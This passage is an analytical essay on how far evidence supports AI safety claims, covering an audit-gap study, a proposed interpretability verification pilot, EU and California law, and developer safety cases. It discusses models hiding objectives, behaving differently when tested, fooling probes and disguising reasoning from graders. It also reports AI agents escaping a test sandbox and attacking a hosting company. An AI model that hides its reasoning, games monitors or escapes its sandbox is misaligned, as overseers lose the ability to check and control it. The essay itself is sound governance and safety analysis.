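Safety claims are often stronger than the evidence behind them. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that cannot support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. "The agent never makes a forbidden promise" would be fragile because the kind of evidence available cannot support it. The 0.1 per cent bound avoids this problem, but it would become fragile if the provider withdrew the model version that the shop had tested,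 because an independent party could no longer reproduce the check.

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now rely on fragile claims about the most serious risks, such as hidden objectives and loss of control. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments. For each one, they compared the model access required for the evidence it accepts with the access outside evaluators usually get, and they call the shortfall the audit gap. Their scale of access has five levels: querying the model, reading the developer's documents, examining activations or gradients, full access to the weights and training data, and inspection by a state with legal powers.

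Three of the 21 instruments are rated red, meaning that checking their claims would take access that outside evaluators don't have at scale. Another 16 are amber, meaning that special access arrangements could partly close the gap. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, is the only one rated partly green, because it mostly limits its claims to what tests can measure. The remaining instrument, a United Nations resolution, has no rating. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original texts.

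They match types of claim to types of evidence as follows.

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Mechanistic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified inputs | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The division makes sense given Santos-Grueiro's theorem about what test results cannot settle. But the table has no row for the absence of a capability, even though Seth and Sankarapu say elsewhere that tests cannot establish limits on catastrophic capability. While one success shows that a model can do something, a failure may mean only that the testers never found the right prompt or that the model held back.

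### The proposed pilot

Seth and Sankarapu do not think mechanistic evidence is ready to fill the gap, so they propose a voluntary pilot with six rules:

1. The developer states a claim of the form "the model reliably does Φ in context C", where the verifier can test Φ on examples the developer has not seen.
2. It supports the claim with ordinary test results and three kinds of internal evidence: a linear probe, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.
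3. An independent body sets minimum standards beforehand. The probe's AUROC must be at least 0.95, and disabling the identified components must change the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. The comparison must show that the mechanism emerged during safety training.
4. The verifier repeats the work inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights secret.
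5. Both sides agree on a limited computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 processor.
6. The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence fails to reproduce.

Probes and smaller-scale patching would already be feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with more than 405 billion parameters, current enclaves are too slow, and developers may not want to share the version of the model from before safety training.

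Fixed standards and compulsory publication are good ideas because they would stop a developer from choosing an easy threshold or hiding a bad result. But the standard for the probe is weaker than it looks, since the *AgentDecept* probe would have passed despite missing most of the bad cases when set to a low false-alarm rate. Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to produce internal patterns that satisfy the probe without affecting the model's behaviour.

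A more basic problem is that, under the first rule, a claim such as "the model has no hidden objective" does not fit the required form unless someone first works out how to test for it. The example given for Φ is refusing to give detailed help with making biological weapons, which testers can observe directly. The pilot could therefore show whether internal evidence is reproducible, but it would not directly check the claims of absence that motivated the proposal.

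### What the EU and California require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. It requires them to evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document that testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack. The article doesn't mention hidden objectives or require providers to prove that a model has none.

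California's SB 53 comes closer to what Seth and Sankarapu describe. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a new frontier model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. Developers therefore have to assess and disclose the risk of loss of control, but they do not have to show that the risk is absent.

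Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 red and Article 55 amber, though they find that both accept the same evidence: tests and documents. The ratings differ because of the properties they think SB 53 presupposes. They acknowledge the objection that many of these instruments may deliberately regulate a developer's procedures because nobody can verify the outcome, but reply that the wording of the laws still implies more than procedures can deliver. For these two laws, the objection seems stronger than the reply.

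Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to one million dollars per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers a reason not to claim more than their evidence supports.

One document can serve both laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses "systemic" for the risks covered by either law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around human oversight.

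### Whether tests are enough

Some researchers think that careful testing within a safety case gives regulators all they need. Aviation and medicine work with estimates of risk, and no high-risk industry relies on proof alone. The Perseverance landing depended on rocket flights as well as a proof about one chip. Seth and Sankarapu agree that tests are often adequate for bounded claims, such as the shop's 0.1 per cent. But they argue that the failures of aircraft and medical devices are better understood than those of language models, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions in which people use them.

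*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has a theory that connects a language model's tested answers to its untested ones. By contrast, if a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour, Newton's second law implies that it will also protect them at lower speeds, because slower crashes involve less force. Drug trials similarly choose patients by traits that biology suggests are important, such as weight.

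They illustrate the problem with an imagined regulator who tests a children's talking toy on six requests. All the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help", as in "Can you help me build a bomb?", and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refused every request containing "help" would pass the test but still answer the request "Provide instructions for building a bomb."

Under its assumptions, the rule of three bounds a model's failure rate without any theory of how the model works. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that no benchmark, however large, can currently be known to indicate how a model will behave in future. But we need a causal theory to extrapolate beyond the sampled population. Engineers have one for crashes, so they can extrapolate from a fast crash to a slow one. Stanovsky and colleagues also accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody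 can explain, so medicine manages with an incomplete theory.

They recommend that a person approve any high-risk decision, and that providers of low-risk systems tell users which failures to expect. The shop's rule already follows the first recommendation by sending large refunds to a manager.

### The arguments developers offer

Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024; a full case could run to hundreds of pages. It considered a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world "probably infeasible", and aimed instead for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. One sketch used evidence from the model's internals, another relied on monitoring and restrictions meant to work even if the model was misaligned, and a third examined what training had rewarded.

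Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 made an argument of this kind about a real model. It rated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. Its main supports included moderate confidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. Both claims rested largely on behavioural evidence, which could have been skewed if the model noticed signs that it was being tested. The argument did not need both claims to be certain, because a model with bad intentions but little skill would still be less dangerous.

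Outsiders have begun to review such arguments. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's evidence that accidentally grading a model's written reasoning during training had not made the model harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Staff from both OpenAI and Redwood contributed to the discussion behind the review, so it was less independent than an audit would be. The review also mentions that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report.

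In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents at an earlier stage, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

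The guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include checking training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, and tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since that could teach the model to disguise it. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, and keep records that nobody can alter. If staff don't respond to an urgent alert, the training run should pause automatically.

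OpenAI also wants someone to look for defeaters. The journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, each of whom could veto the training run. If someone later found a flaw that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company would start a prepared plan to pause the affected runs. The dissenter and the leaders would work for OpenAI, though auditors would get enough access to check the argument.

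By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains which safeguards the company relies on most at each stage. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. It does not rely on sandboxes alone, because in July 2026 its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

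This order is practical, since a coding agent that cannot access anything is little use to customers. But it makes the argument depend more on the model's own behaviour just as people begin to use the model in situations that nobody tested. Developers can in principle prove properties of a sandbox's code, although OpenAI describes testing the sandbox by attacking it. Their evidence for alignment is mostly behavioural.

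The shop cannot adopt its provider's safety case as its own. OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude deployment, and Buhl and colleagues' discussion of developers excludes companies that build products on someone else's model. A provider could show that its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe without addressing promises of 240-dollar refunds. The shop would still have to sample its own customers' conversations and check whether anyone had added another route to the payment tool.
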